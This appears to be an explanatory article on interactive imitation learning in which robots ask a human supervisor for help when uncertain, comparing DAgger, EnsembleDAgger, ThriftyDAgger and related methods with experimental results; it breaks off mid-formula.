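# Robots that ask for human help when their models are uncertain

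## What it means for a robot to ask for help

Some robots work alone most of the time and call a person when their estimated uncertainty gets too high. This person, called the supervisor, may answer a question, choose between options or steer the robot through the difficult part before it continues alone. Researchers have built such systems for robot arms, mobile robots and simulated cars, and companies that run driverless taxis or warehouse robots also rely on human staff when a machine encounters something new. An inaccurate uncertainty estimate can lead a robot to call too rarely and break things, or to call so often that it takes up nearly as much human attention as a robot with no autonomy.

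### Imitation learning and the growth of errors

Most of these systems grew out of imitation learning. A supervisor performs a task many times while the robot records its sensor readings and the supervisor's actions. A learning algorithm then fits a policy, a function that turns the robot's current observation into its next action, to match the supervisor's actions as closely as possible. The simplest version, behaviour cloning, consists of only these steps.

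Copying of this kind goes wrong because a robot's actions determine what it observes next. A driving policy that steers slightly too far left puts the car where the supervisor never drove. The recordings contain no action to copy there, so the next error is likely to be larger, and the car drifts further. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) shows how bad this can get. If a policy errs with probability ε at each step in the states that the supervisor visited, then over a task of T steps the expected number of mistakes can reach T²ε in the worst case. One factor of T counts the steps at which a first mistake can happen, and the other counts the later steps at which it can cause more mistakes. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the robot would average 0.1 mistakes per run if mistakes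 did not lead to further mistakes, compared with 10 in the worst case.

Ross and colleagues saw the effect in two video games. They trained a simple controller to steer a kart in Super Tux Kart from the screen image, with a human player as supervisor. When it learned only from laps that the human drove, extra laps brought no improvement because they were all much alike and did not include recoveries from the learner's own mistakes. In Super Mario Bros., the supervisor was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The learned player often got stuck when it ended up right against one.

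DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) collects the missing examples in the places the robot reaches. The supervisor first demonstrates the task, and the algorithm trains a policy. The policy then runs, and the supervisor labels each state it visits with the action they would have taken. The algorithm adds these labels to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the combined set, and repeats the cycle. In early rounds the supervisor may also take some of the actions, so that a poor first policy does not fill the data with irrelevant situations. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the policy never fell off the kart track.

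DAgger also has a better guarantee. The extra cost grows roughly as uTε, where ε is the error rate in states that the robot itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the supervisor then takes over. If the supervisor can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost no longer grows quadratically. But u may be as large as T when one mistake can ruin the whole run, and the guarantee is then no better than for plain copying.

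Later theory has strengthened the case against pure copying for robots. The quadratic bound suits discrete choices such as button presses, but most robots output continuous quantities. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that with continuous actions, the error of a smooth, deterministic policy can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the physical system damps disturbances by itself. Two now-common techniques eased the problem in their simulations: diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, and action chunking, in which the robot commits to several actions at once. The paper also proves that, for unstable systems, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential error growth. *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) notes that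 even large vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, can drift from their training data through noise or accumulated control errors.

### Who decides when help comes

In DAgger, the supervisor labels states while the robot's policy is partly or fully in control. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) argues that this can lower safety, and that people probably give worse labels when they are not fully in control, because the machine seems to lag behind their commands. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) adds that DAgger's original rule for sharing control ignores how dangerous the policy's proposed action is.

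Many later schemes therefore give the supervisor full control for a stretch of time, called an intervention. The schemes differ in who starts the intervention. In a human-gated scheme such as HG-DAgger, the supervisor watches the robot and takes over when it seems likely to fail. In a robot-gated scheme, the robot asks for help, and the supervisor can do other work until then.

A person watching a robot can catch errors that the robot's own uncertainty estimate misses, but they have to watch all the time. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, considered this impractical when a small staff oversees a large fleet, as in a warehouse. Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026), in *Reward-DAgger*, give the same reason for letting the robot initiate requests for help. People are also bad at this kind of watching. As a robot improves, its failures become rare, and people who monitor displays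 for rare events respond more slowly and miss more of them as time passes, according to the research reviewed in *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*. Most of the decline comes within the first 15 minutes, according to the review in *Underload on the Road*, a study of partially automated driving.

A drawback of robot-gated help is the context switch. Each request pulls the supervisor away from other tasks, and they must figure out what the robot is facing, take control, and later return to what they were doing. Hoque and colleagues define the supervisor's burden as the number of handovers multiplied by the time each one takes, including both the switching delay and the intervention itself. By this measure, ten brief requests can easily be a greater burden than one long one.

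### Reasons for asking

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the cup on the shelf. If the cup is clear glass and the robot has trained only with opaque ones, the situation is unfamiliar, and a demonstration would supply data that the policy lacks. If the cup is ordinary but the shelf is so crowded that an error of a centimetre would knock something over, the robot may have plenty of demonstrations and still be likely to fail. Hoque and colleagues call such places bottlenecks, and give the example of moving an eating utensil close to a person's mouth. If there are two cups on the table, the robot could move either one well, but it needs the supervisor to say which one they meant.

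A trigger that detects one of these conditions can miss the others. A novelty measure will not flag a crowded shelf that the robot has seen a hundred times, and an instruction can be unclear even when the scene is familiar and the task is easy. KnowNo, a planner built on a language model, handles unclear instructions with conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of possible answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate. If the set has more than one answer, the robot asks for help.

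Statisticians call uncertainty due to unfamiliarity epistemic uncertainty. It comes from a lack of relevant training data and shrinks as data are added. The remaining uncertainty, called aleatoric, comes from randomness, such as noise in a sensor or a ball that may bounce either way. More data help a model measure this randomness but do not remove it. Researchers often estimate epistemic uncertainty by training an ensemble, which is several networks for the same task. The networks tend to give similar outputs where they had training data and different outputs where they had none, and EnsembleDAgger uses these differences to decide when to hand control to a human.

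A robot may never stop asking for help if it mistakes a choice between acceptable actions for a gap in its knowledge. *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2009) describes a supervisor who meets an obstacle with free space on both sides and sometimes goes left, sometimes right. The data then contain two different actions for the same state. The policy's confidence there stays low, so the robot requests another demonstration, which is as arbitrary as the earlier ones. In follow-up work, Chernova and Veloso had the policy represent such a choice explicitly, as a state with more than one acceptable action.

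Even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not measure danger. Menda and colleagues connect the two by assuming that supervisors keep away from hazards, so that states that look unlike the demonstrations are probably closer to a hazard. This is reasonable for a car near a wall, but new wallpaper can make a kitchen unfamiliar to a robot without making it dangerous.

### Four outcomes and one threshold

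A robot asks for help when its uncertainty score is above a threshold, and otherwise it continues alone. A request is needed if the robot would have failed without help, and needless if it would have succeeded. Continuing is a missed hazard in the first case and a correct silence in the second.

In an invented example, a robot faces ten situations. It needs help in four of them, which have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. It would manage the other six alone, and their scores are 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1.

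| Threshold | Needed requests | Missed hazards | Needless requests | Correct silences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.65 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.45 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each step down the table removes one missed hazard and adds one needless request. No threshold brings both to zero, because a harmless situation scores 0.8 and a dangerous one 0.3. Only a better score could rank those two correctly. Which row is best depends on how harmful each error is. Someone teaching a robot to stack blocks might accept a few dropped blocks in exchange for fewer requests, but an operator of driverless cars could not accept missed hazards for that reason.

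Li and colleagues measured both kinds of error in experiments by recording the share of failed runs in which a trigger fired and the share of successful runs in which it did not. For their own trigger, the average of the two shares reached at least 0.96 on each of four simulated tasks at the most accurate setting. This trigger uses a separate model to estimate task progress from camera images, rather than using the policy's uncertainty, and the robot asks for help when progress drops or stalls. In their tests on a real arm, two uncertainty-based schemes, ThriftyDAgger and Diff-DAgger, frequently interrupted runs that were going well.

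Counts like these leave out timing. A call during a failing run counts as correct even if the cup is already on the floor, so Li and colleagues also recorded how early each trigger fired and plotted accuracy against delay. They acknowledge that their own trigger is a poor fit for high-risk work because it responds only once a failure shows. They propose combining it with a world model, a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe after a given action. The robot could then call for help before making the mistake.

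### Earlier robots that asked

Robot-gated help is older than DAgger. In a 2009 study by Chernova and Veloso, a simulated car drove at 60 miles per hour through slower traffic and could keep its lane or move one lane left or right. The car requested a demonstration if its state was too far from every earlier demonstration, with the limit set at three times the average distance between neighbouring examples. It also requested one if the policy's confidence in the chosen action was too low, which happened mostly where demonstrations of different actions overlapped.

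The way the confidence threshold was set strongly affected how many demonstrations the car received before it stopped asking for help. With one fixed threshold, which the researchers picked by hand, it stopped after 1,008 demonstrations. It stopped after 504 when the algorithm computed a separate threshold for each boundary between actions, using the confidence of its own past misclassifications. Both cars still hit other vehicles after they had stopped asking, and spent 3.8 and 1.9 percent of their driving time, respectively, in contact with one. Typically the car merged too close to another and touched its bumper. It made these errors with high confidence, so it did not ask for help, and the errors went away only when a watching supervisor corrected them afterwards.

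The car learned to drive without collisions after 703 demonstrations when it could both ask for help and be corrected, and after 547 when it could only be corrected. Chernova and Veloso attribute the roughly 150 extra demonstrations to requests in states where the car would have acted correctly anyway. But the car collided 278 times during training when it could not ask, compared with 188 times when it could. One of the two researchers gave all the demonstrations, so the exact counts may not carry over to other people.

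*An Effective Personal Mobile Robot Agent Through Symbiotic Human-Robot Interaction* (Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso, 2010) describes CoBot, a wheeled robot at Carnegie Mellon University that led visitors to meetings in an office building and asked them for help. It always asked for help with doors and coffee, since it had no arms, but it asked about its location only when it was uncertain. CoBot used WiFi signals to make a set of guesses about its position. The two signs of uncertainty were guesses that were too widely spread and guesses that called for different next moves. On one 818-metre schedule of twelve meetings, CoBot asked 62 times when either sign was enough to prompt a question and 8 times when both were required. Requiring both also gave the shortest total time, 1,653 seconds, compared with 2,015 when either was enough and 1,692 without any questions. In a separate trial, four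 of five visitors said that CoBot asked too often, though four of the five would use it again.

More recent work tries to reduce such requests by estimating whether help would be useful. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained an alert system on records of past interventions, so that a four-legged robot calls a person mainly when it is unlikely to make progress alone and the person can probably help. Twenty people supervised the robot while also checking images for it. They received an average of 10.7 alerts in a ten-minute session, compared with 17 from a system with fixed rules, and the robot explored 678 square metres instead of 596.

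## EnsembleDAgger, which hands over when its networks disagree

EnsembleDAgger is a training method in which a robot and its supervisor share control, and a rule determines at every step whose action the robot carries out. Menda and colleagues created this rule in 2018 by adding a measure of the robot's uncertainty to an older test that only compared the robot's action with the supervisor's. Many later robots use the same measure to trigger a call for help.

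### The two conditions

The older test comes from SafeDAgger, which *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced for simulated cars. At each step, SafeDAgger computes the discrepancy, the squared distance between the robot's proposed action and the action the supervisor would take. The robot acts if the discrepancy is at most a threshold τ, and otherwise the supervisor acts.

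Calculating the discrepancy requires knowing the supervisor's action, so Zhang and Cho trained a second network to predict from the camera image whether the discrepancy would exceed τ. They set τ at 0.0025 for the steering angle, which marked about a fifth of the first training images as unsafe. The second network seemed to flag mainly other cars and sharp curves. With this network's help, a car that had learned only by copying drove the test tracks without fault. A rule-based driver, standing in for a human supervisor, had control 7.1 percent of the time on empty roads and 10.8 percent in traffic.

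Menda and colleagues objected to the single threshold, τ, because a steering error that is harmless on an open road can cause a crash beside a wall. Any one value will be too strict in some places or too loose in others. Ideally the limit would tighten as the robot got closer to danger, but a robot without a model of its surroundings cannot tell how close it is. They therefore used the robot's uncertainty as a substitute for that distance.

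To measure doubt, they trained an ensemble whose networks learn from the same data but start from different random weights. Each network proposes an action. The mean of the proposals is the action the robot would take, and their variance is its doubt. The robot acts only if both of these hold:

- the discrepancy between the mean action and the supervisor's action is at most τ
- the doubt is at most a second threshold, χ

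Suppose the action is a single steering command, the supervisor would choose 0.15, and the thresholds are τ = 0.5 and χ = 0.05.

| Outputs of five networks | Mean | Discrepancy | Doubt | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.13, 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.0016 | 0.0002 | Robot |
| 0.6, −0.4, 0.1, 0.9, −0.7 | 0.10 | 0.0025 | 0.356 | Supervisor |
| 0.94, 0.95, 0.96, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.00004 | Supervisor |

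The networks in the middle row disagree. Their outputs differ from the mean by 0.5, −0.5, 0, 0.8 and −0.8, and the average of the squared differences is 0.356, about seven times the limit. But the sharp left and right turns cancel out, so the mean agrees with the supervisor by chance, and SafeDAgger's test alone would have let the robot drive. In the bottom row, the networks agree on a hard turn that the supervisor would not make, and only the discrepancy condition prevents the robot from making it.

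An ensemble is one of several ways to get a spread of actions. In the earlier *DropoutDAgger*, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017) used a single network and switched off random parts of it at each query. They later fitted a curve to eight points with both methods, and the ensemble's error bars looked more like those of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty increases with distance from the data. The simplest ensemble also needed fewer passes through the data, 300 compared with 2,400 for dropout.

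### From familiarity to safety

Using uncertainty as a warning of danger depends on the assumption that supervisors keep their distance from hazards, which makes unfamiliar states riskier. Since the robot's uncertainty rises in unfamiliar states, it should have less freedom to depart from the supervisor's action when its uncertainty is high. Menda and colleagues tried a discrepancy limit that shrank smoothly as uncertainty grew, but chose two fixed thresholds because they are easier to interpret.

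*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) points out that low variance alone does not prove that a situation is familiar, because an ensemble can agree by coincidence where it has had no training. Disagreement can mislead too. Menda and colleagues assume that the supervisor mostly has one way of doing the task, but when there are several good solutions, the ensemble may split between them, a problem that Diff-DAgger addresses.

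The assumption about margins fails whenever the task takes the robot close to danger. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) gives the example of a robot inserting a pod into a container. Near the container, only a particular sequence of movements works, and any deviation drives the pod into the rim. Every successful demonstration passes through this bottleneck, so the networks are unlikely to disagree there. Menda and colleagues acknowledged the problem and left it for future work.

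### The pendulum and the runner

Their own experiments avoided bottlenecks. In the first, the robot had to stabilise an inverted pendulum, with a control formula as the supervisor and an ensemble of ten networks as the learner. Two numbers, the angle and its rate of change, describe the pendulum's state completely, so the researchers could map the "permitted set", their name for all the states in which a rule let the robot act.

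To compare doubt with discrepancy fairly, EnsembleDAgger gave both rules a permitted set of the same size. That size grew with each round of training, and a search found the values of χ and τ that matched it. The doubt rule permitted states near those the supervisor had already labelled. The discrepancy rule permitted states scattered over the map, because in places without data the learned function sometimes crosses the correct one by chance, and many of these places were dangerous.

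The two rules also produced different training data. Under the doubt rule, the robot moved the pendulum to the edge of the states it knew, where the supervisor took over and showed it something new. Under the discrepancy rule, the robot rarely left the supervisor's path, and its data were hardly more informative than plain demonstrations.

An appendix reports failure rates with thresholds fixed in advance. A run failed if the pendulum reached a state from which the supervisor could not recover it. With χ at 0.001, the doubt rule had no failures in 30 repetitions of six rounds. The discrepancy rule failed in some runs at both τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.05, though the stricter 0.05 reduced failures and slowed learning. These failure rates are weaker evidence than the maps. The discrepancy rule's permitted sets were many times larger at these settings, so some of its extra failures may come from a looser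 threshold rather than a worse signal.

The second experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner with six control outputs. The supervisor was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and five networks learned from it over seven rounds, each of which added one run of up to 100 steps. Menda and colleagues tried five values of each threshold and repeated every setting 100 times. They recorded how well the learner ran alone and how well it ran together with the supervisor. They used the joint score as a proxy for safety because HalfCheetah has no crashes to count.

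For the same loss in joint score, using doubt alone produced a better learner than using discrepancy alone. Using both conditions always raised the joint score, as expected from a stricter rule, but it improved the learner only with the thresholds in the table above, and then only slightly. The researchers tested only five pairs of thresholds, all with the same ratio of τ to χ, so a better pair may exist.

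A more recent comparison found that EnsembleDAgger's advantage over SafeDAgger was less consistent. *DISEIL* (Khanal, A V and Rana, 2026) gave each of several methods 20 extra demonstrations on five simulated tasks, once with exact states as input and once with images. EnsembleDAgger's policy had a higher success rate than SafeDAgger's in five of the ten settings, a lower one in three, and the same in two. Most of the gaps were a few points. The exception was a wiping task with images, where EnsembleDAgger reached 84.4 percent and SafeDAgger 69.6.

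Khanal and colleagues' own method had the highest success rate in every setting, with one tie, although it uses Diff-DAgger's test for when a run goes wrong, unchanged. It groups the robot's failures by type and requests a demonstration for a type that is both common and severe. With so few demonstrations, what the supervisor demonstrates may affect learning as much as when the robot asks. Khanal and colleagues measured only how well the policies worked after training, so the results don't show which trigger prevents more accidents during training.

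### A supervisor at every step

EnsembleDAgger in its original form requires the supervisor's attention at every step. Its training loop records what the supervisor would do even when the robot acts, and the rule's discrepancy condition compares the supervisor's action with the robot's. Menda and colleagues remark that the rule requires the supervisor's action only when doubt is low. But when doubt is high the supervisor has to control the robot, so a human would be busy either way. Their aim was to limit risk while the robot learns, and they say explicitly that they were not concerned with reducing the number of queries within a run.

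Dropping the discrepancy condition turns the method into a way of asking for help, because the robot can compute its doubt alone and call someone when its doubt exceeds χ. Later studies often test this version under the name EnsembleDAgger. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, use doubt to start an intervention and discrepancy to end it, which requires no extra work from the supervisor, who is already in control. Without discrepancy as a trigger, the method loses the protection in the bottom row of the table, so the robot won't call for help if all the networks confidently make the same mistake.

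### Hazards that doubt misses

Oh and Matsubara (2024), in *Leveraging Demonstrator-perceived Precision for Safe Interactive Imitation Learning of Clearance-limited Tasks*, tested the doubt-only version in a simulation where a small disc had to pass through openings 3 and 1.5 centimetres wide without touching the walls. A program acted as supervisor. They set each trigger to mark about the riskiest fifth of the training data. With EnsembleDAgger, 73 percent of runs during training succeeded. The method asked for help when the disc strayed far from the demonstrations, but let the disc continue alone through the openings, where small errors caused collisions.

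Their alternative multiplies the ensemble's variance by an estimate of how much precision each location requires. It learns this estimate from the supervisor's speed, since people slow down in tight spaces. The same amount of disagreement can then trigger a request for help near an obstacle but not in the open. The better of its two versions succeeded in 96 percent of training runs. Hoque and colleagues added a separate estimate of the risk of failure to ThriftyDAgger for the same reason, and it succeeded in 78 percent.

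The difference was larger on a real arm. Four people with robotics experience taught it to reach for a shaft between obstacles and to thread a ring onto a peg with 2 millimetres of clearance. During training, EnsembleDAgger succeeded in 41 percent of runs on the first task and 40 percent on the second, while the speed-based method succeeded every time on both. EnsembleDAgger also used more interventions, averaging 16.5 and 20.3 per training session on the two tasks, compared with 10.5 and 16.0 for the speed-based method. It asked for help at the start of the movement, where the arm's position varied at random, but not beside the obstacles.

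Missing these hazards also harmed learning. Many runs ended in a collision before the arm reached the later part of the task, so the supervisors had fewer chances to teach that part. Policies trained with EnsembleDAgger succeeded alone in 42.5 and 55 percent of tests, compared with 100 percent for the speed-based alternative. In the simpler simulation, the two methods' policies had not differed significantly. Oh and Matsubara acknowledge that a supervisor who hurries through narrow places would teach the speed-based method that those places need little precision.

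Other road users can also create danger in a familiar scene. In a driving simulation by Cai and colleagues, the car in front suddenly turned right and the supervisor judged intervention necessary, but the ensemble's variance did not reach the threshold. The variance did reach it on a later curve, although the learner was driving correctly. Much like SafeDAgger, their own system trains a network to recognise actions that differ from the supervisor's, but the network also learns to predict such differences at later steps.

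With 2,000 steps of supervision, this system produced a driving policy that succeeded in 82 percent of tests, compared with 60 percent for EnsembleDAgger. The supervisor controlled 24 percent of training steps, compared with 55 percent for EnsembleDAgger. Much of the gain came from anticipation, since success fell to 57 percent without it. Discrepancy had worked less well than doubt in Menda and colleagues' experiments, but they measured it only for the current step, and predicting later mistakes can be far more useful. The supervisors were trained networks, so the study did not test how people would respond to the requests.

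### Setting the doubt threshold

Menda and colleagues did not offer a method for choosing χ. Oh and Matsubara found that, between 0.0001 and 0.001, values of χ that raised success during training lowered the success of the finished policy.

In HG-DAgger, Kelly and colleagues derived a threshold from the supervisor's takeovers. At each takeover, the system records the ensemble's doubt. When training ends, it averages the last quarter of these records, because they come from policies most like the finished one. If there were 16 takeovers and the doubts recorded at the last four were 0.04, 0.05, 0.07 and 0.08, the threshold would be 0.06. For a robot with several outputs, doubt is the square root of the sum of the squared variances.

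They tested the threshold with a simulated car that wove between parked vehicles. The car collided about 0.6 times per kilometre when it started in states with doubt below the threshold, and 7.5 times when it started above. It left the road 0.6 and 12.1 times per kilometre, respectively. Both groups of starting states came from the same range of positions and speeds, so the difference was not due to extremely dangerous starts above the threshold. On 40 random road layouts, the threshold was also close to the best value for telling free road from occupied space.

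Kelly and colleagues used the threshold to judge the finished policy, not to decide when the robot should ask for help. If it had been used that way in the invented example, a robot that asked at 0.06 would have stayed silent in two of the four situations in which the person took over. The records also contain no doubt values from moments when the person let the robot continue, so they cannot show how many needless requests a given threshold would cause. Collecting the records requires a person to watch the whole time.

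A good threshold may stop working as the robot learns from the help it requests, because retraining changes the uncertainty that the threshold is applied to. Li and colleagues note that triggers based on a policy's own uncertainty are specific to one version of the policy and need recalibration after it is retrained on new corrections.

### CubeDAgger and abrupt handovers

In *CubeDAgger*, Kobayashi (2026) tries to make the threshold more dependable by changing how the networks are trained. Training penalises the networks if the one furthest from the supervisor's action is further away than the doubt threshold. It also penalises them if they all match that action perfectly, because if the networks were identical, disagreement could not signal doubt. The threshold is therefore related in a known way to how much disagreement training allows.

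CubeDAgger also replaces switching with a weighted combination of the networks' actions and the supervisor's, giving the supervisor's more weight when the two are far apart. This matters because a sudden change of command can unbalance a moving robot. The last change adds slowly varying noise to the networks' actions so that the robot meets more situations without jittering. The supervisor still gives a command at every step, as in the original EnsembleDAgger.

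In three simulated tasks, EnsembleDAgger often performed badly during training when its discrepancy limit was loose. A strict limit prevented this, but the resulting policies coped poorly with disturbances. CubeDAgger's policies handled disturbances better than those trained under either limit, and its performance during training dropped much less than EnsembleDAgger's did under the loose limit.

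Kobayashi then had a person teach a four-legged robot to scoop up three balls with a net. Under EnsembleDAgger, the untrained robot kept control early in each run and moved wrongly. The supervisor could force a handover by giving exaggerated commands, which pushed the discrepancy over its limit, but the robot then carried out those commands and sometimes hit a wall. Teaching this way was too tiring to repeat, so EnsembleDAgger had only one trial. CubeDAgger had three, each with 30 minutes of teaching, and its policies later collected all three balls in 8 of 15 tests. Most failures occurred when the net hid the last ball.

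## ThriftyDAgger, which asks within a set budget

EnsembleDAgger's measure of doubt misses danger in familiar situations, and the method offers no way to choose the threshold. Hoque and colleagues addressed both problems in ThriftyDAgger. Their robot also estimates how likely it is to fail, and it sets its thresholds from a budget, the share of steps at which the supervisor is willing to be asked for help.

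### Novelty and risk

ThriftyDAgger's first score, novelty, is essentially EnsembleDAgger's variance, averaged over the components of the action, such as sideways movement and rotation. ThriftyDAgger trains its five networks on different random samples of the supervisor's data.

The second score, risk, is 1 − Q(s, a). Another network estimates Q(s, a), the chance that the robot will reach its goal if it takes action a in state s and then follows its own policy. The estimate discounts a success k steps away by a factor of γ^k, but γ is 0.9999, so in practice Q is close to the probability of success. A certain success 100 steps away still counts as 0.99.

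The recordings do not contain the true chance of success in each state, so the network has to learn it backwards from the goal. Each recorded step consists of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. The training target for Q(s, a) is

- 1, if s is a goal state
- γ × Q(s′, π(s′)) otherwise, where π(s′) is the action that the robot's policy would take next

Training reduces the squared difference between the network's output and this target. Suppose the robot must thread a ring onto a peg. Once the network outputs about 1 for a ring on the peg, the target for the state one step earlier becomes 0.9999, and high values spread back through the run in the same way. If the ring is wedged against the side of the peg and the robot's own actions never free it, no high value reaches that state and its risk stays high. The target uses the robot's next action even if a person made the recording,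 because the score has to estimate how well the robot would do alone.

The network also needs recordings of the robot's own attempts, including failures. To collect these in the main experiment, the robot made ten attempts alone every 2,000 steps. Hoque and colleagues argue that the estimate can be fairly crude, since it only has to separate risky states from the rest. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that the method's performance is limited by the quality of its two estimates.

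### Asking and handing back

The robot asks for help if either the novelty or the risk of its current state exceeds a limit. It asks in any novel state, so the risk score matters only in familiar ones. This is deliberate, because the risk network is unreliable far from its training data.

Control returns to the robot only when its proposed action is close to what the supervisor is doing and the risk is below a second limit, lower than the one for asking. With a single limit, a robot whose risk hovered around it would keep passing control back and forth. Engineers call the gap between the two limits hysteresis.

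The stricter return rule comes from *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), an earlier method by much the same group, who noticed that SafeDAgger often ended interventions too early. SafeDAgger predicts the discrepancy between the robot's and the supervisor's actions, and uses that prediction to decide both when to ask for help and when to hand control back. But once the supervisor is in control, the robot can observe their action and compute the true discrepancy. LazyDAgger uses this true discrepancy and returns control only when it falls well below the limit for asking. It also adds noise to the supervisor's actions during training, so that the recordings cover more of the states around the difficulty. On three simulated walking and running robots, LazyDAgger reduced context switches by 79, 56 and 46 percent compared with SafeDAgger.

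The return rule made a large difference in a test where a real robot arm had to smooth a crumpled cloth, align it and fold it into a triangle. LazyDAgger and SafeDAgger used the same rule for asking, but LazyDAgger completed eight of its ten trials and SafeDAgger completed two of its ten. LazyDAgger switched control 21 times in total, counting both directions, compared with 53 for SafeDAgger, although its supervisor performed more actions (43 compared with 34). SafeDAgger's interventions tended to end before the cloth was past the difficult part, and five of its trials ran out of time. Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot did not ask for help when its action was far from the correct one, a problem that a better rule for ending interventions cannot fix.

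### A budget in place of thresholds

With ThriftyDAgger, the supervisor chooses α, the desired share of steps at which the robot makes a request. The robot then sets its novelty and risk limits for asking at the (1 − α) quantile of the scores from states it has already visited. If α is 1 percent and the robot has visited 1,000 states, about ten of them are above the novelty limit and about ten are above the risk limit. The robot recomputes the limits after every run. For returning control, the risk limit is the median of past risk scores, and the discrepancy limit is the average discrepancy on the supervisor's data.

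Because novelty and risk each get their own quantile, the robot can ask up to twice as often as its budget allows. With a target of 1 percent, it asks at 1 percent of steps if the most novel states are also the riskiest, and at 2 percent if the two groups don't overlap. Using that target, Hoque and colleagues measured switches due to novelty at 1.15 percent of steps and switches due to risk at 0.79 percent. They describe both as approximately within budget, but the total is 1.94 percent if no switch counts as both. The totals from training suggest some overlap, since 84 requests in 5,847 steps of robot control is about 1.4 percent.

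The budget α also doesn't limit how long each intervention lasts, so it doesn't set the share of time the supervisor spends in control. In that same training run, with α at 1 percent, the supervisor was in control for 4,153 of 10,000 steps.

Setting the limits at a quantile of past scores also doesn't cap future requests. If someone changes the lighting, almost every state could score above the old limits, and the robot would keep calling for help until it recomputed them. But recomputing the limits as the robot improves leads to unnecessary requests, because even a robot that has mastered its task has a riskiest 1 percent of states.

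Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2025) also encountered this effect with a quantile threshold in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction*. Their method requests a label for any state that is too far from the states the supervisor has already labelled. Recomputing the threshold during training kept the request rate roughly constant, when it should have fallen as the labelled data covered more states. They therefore compute the threshold only once, from the first policy.

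The researchers also found that ThriftyDAgger's budget needed tuning for each task. In simulation, with trained programs as supervisors, the smallest target rate at which most runs matched the supervisor's performance was 10 percent for balancing a double pendulum, 25 percent for a hopping robot and 40 percent for an arm that pushed a cylinder. Even 40 percent was often too little for the pushing task. All five runs matched the supervisor when they started from 1,000 examples, but only one of five did when they started from 20,000. The fixed-threshold method succeeded in every pushing run with less than half as many requests as ThriftyDAgger. On the hopping task, however, ThriftyDAgger used the fewest labels, 28 percent as many as DAgger, compared with 37 percent for the fixed threshold and 86 percent for EnsembleDAgger.

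### Threading a ring onto a peg

The main test of ThriftyDAgger used a simulated arm that had to pick up a ring from a random position and thread it onto a peg. Both steps require precision. Each interactive method started from the same 30 demonstrations and trained for 10,000 steps, with a person taking over by keyboard. Hoque and colleagues then tested each policy 100 times alone and 20 times with a supervisor available. They also tested versions of ThriftyDAgger that used only one of its two scores.

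| Method | Successes alone, of 100 | Successes with help, of 20 | Interventions per training run | Human actions per training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 | 3.89 | 19.8 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 | 1.46 | 13.2 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20 | 1.49 | 20.3 |
| ThriftyDAgger, risk only | 49 | 12 | 0.79 | 35.1 |
| ThriftyDAgger, novelty only | 49 | 18 | 0.99 | 7.8 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 | 0.88 | 43.6 |

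The last two columns cover successful runs only. Behaviour cloning, which received extra demonstrations in place of interventions, succeeded 24 times out of 100.

Removing either score lowered autonomous success to 49, but novelty contributed more to catching hazards. The risk-only robot asked for help 12 times in its 20 assisted runs and failed 8 of those runs, while the novelty-only robot asked 30 times and failed twice. On a harder task, stacking one block on another, the risk-only version succeeded without help in 8 of 100 tests, the novelty-only version in 31 and the full method in 52. In these tests, a learned estimate of risk therefore helped when combined with novelty but worked poorly in its place.

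ThriftyDAgger had a higher autonomous success rate than HG-DAgger, in which a person chooses when to take over. Hoque and colleagues conclude that the robot's requests were as informative as interventions chosen by an expert. But ThriftyDAgger's supervisor supplied 4,153 new actions during training, 2.4 times as many as HG-DAgger's 1,705, so the policy may have done better because it had more data. More data cannot be the whole explanation, since the risk-only version also collected more new actions than HG-DAgger (2,555) and did worse. On block stacking, HG-DAgger was slightly ahead, with 56 successes.

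Each method was trained only once, so some of the differences may be due to luck. The perfect score with help is also less conclusive than it looks, because a robot that failed in 14 percent of runs would still complete all 20 about 5 percent of the time. ThriftyDAgger completed 76 of 86 runs during training, when its policy was weaker, while HG-DAgger completed all 83.

### What an intervention costs

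ThriftyDAgger interrupted its supervisor less often than HG-DAgger did, but kept them for longer. The burden measure of Hoque and colleagues weighs one against the other. In symbols, the burden per run is

B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of interventions, I is the average number of human actions in each, and L is the time it takes to switch to the robot and back. The unit is a timestep, the time that one action takes. Since C × I is the number of human actions per run, the training figures give

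- ThriftyDAgger: B = 0.88L + 43.6
- HG-DAgger: B = 1.49L + 20.3

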